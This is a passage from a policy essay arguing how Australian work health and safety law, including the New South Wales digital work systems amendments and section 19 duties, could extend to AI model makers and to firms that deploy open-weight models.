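The government's announced standards are more direct, because they set a condition on doing business. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that they would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. This works best for hosted models, because the laboratory can be identified, has paying customers in Australia, and still runs the service, so a regulator can order it to change or suspend that service. It works badly for open weights, which an Australian firm can download from a company that has never sold anything in Australia. Treating the firm that puts a downloaded model into a product as an importer would cover that case, which suggests using both rules.

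### Whether existing law is enough

The last objection is that Australia already has the law it needs. Mallesons reports that many people thought the New South Wales changes were unnecessary because section 19 already covers new systems and processes. It also asks whether a more prescriptive duty might adapt less well to later technology. The minister agreed that the existing duty covered these risks and described the change as removing ambiguity. The Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, took a similar view of AI in general, urging the government in August 2025 to pause the mandatory guardrails until reviews had found where existing law fell short.

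For the warehouse company, section 19 was already sufficient before the New South Wales Act, and an employer that ignored it is unlikely to comply just because a second provision repeats the duty. The new provisions may still help in practice, because an inspector can point to a list that includes workloads and discrimination and ask what the company did about each.

The argument is much weaker for upstream firms. Looking for gaps in existing law is a good method, and whether software counts as plant is one such gap. A software firm can read Safe Work Australia's guidance, take legal advice, and learn only that its duties depend on whether a court would call a rostering assistant a tool. A regulator that seldom prosecutes machine makers, for whom the law is clear, is unlikely to spend its budget on settling the question in court.

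Parliaments could close the gap without a separate AI statute by applying sections 22 to 26 to digital work systems as well as plant. There is some precedent for going beyond physical goods. Western Australia already places a duty on businesses that provide work safety services, although opinions of it in the national review were as mixed as those of the New South Wales duty. The New South Wales Bill counted any algorithm as a digital work system, which, read literally, includes a spreadsheet formula that adds up hours. That matters little while the duty falls on the employer, who has to manage the work anyway. An upstream duty should have a narrower definition, covering systems that allocate, direct or monitor work and any model they rely on to do so. The laboratory would then have a duty over a model it had never sold to a warehouse, but only to the extent that it could influence or control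 the risk.
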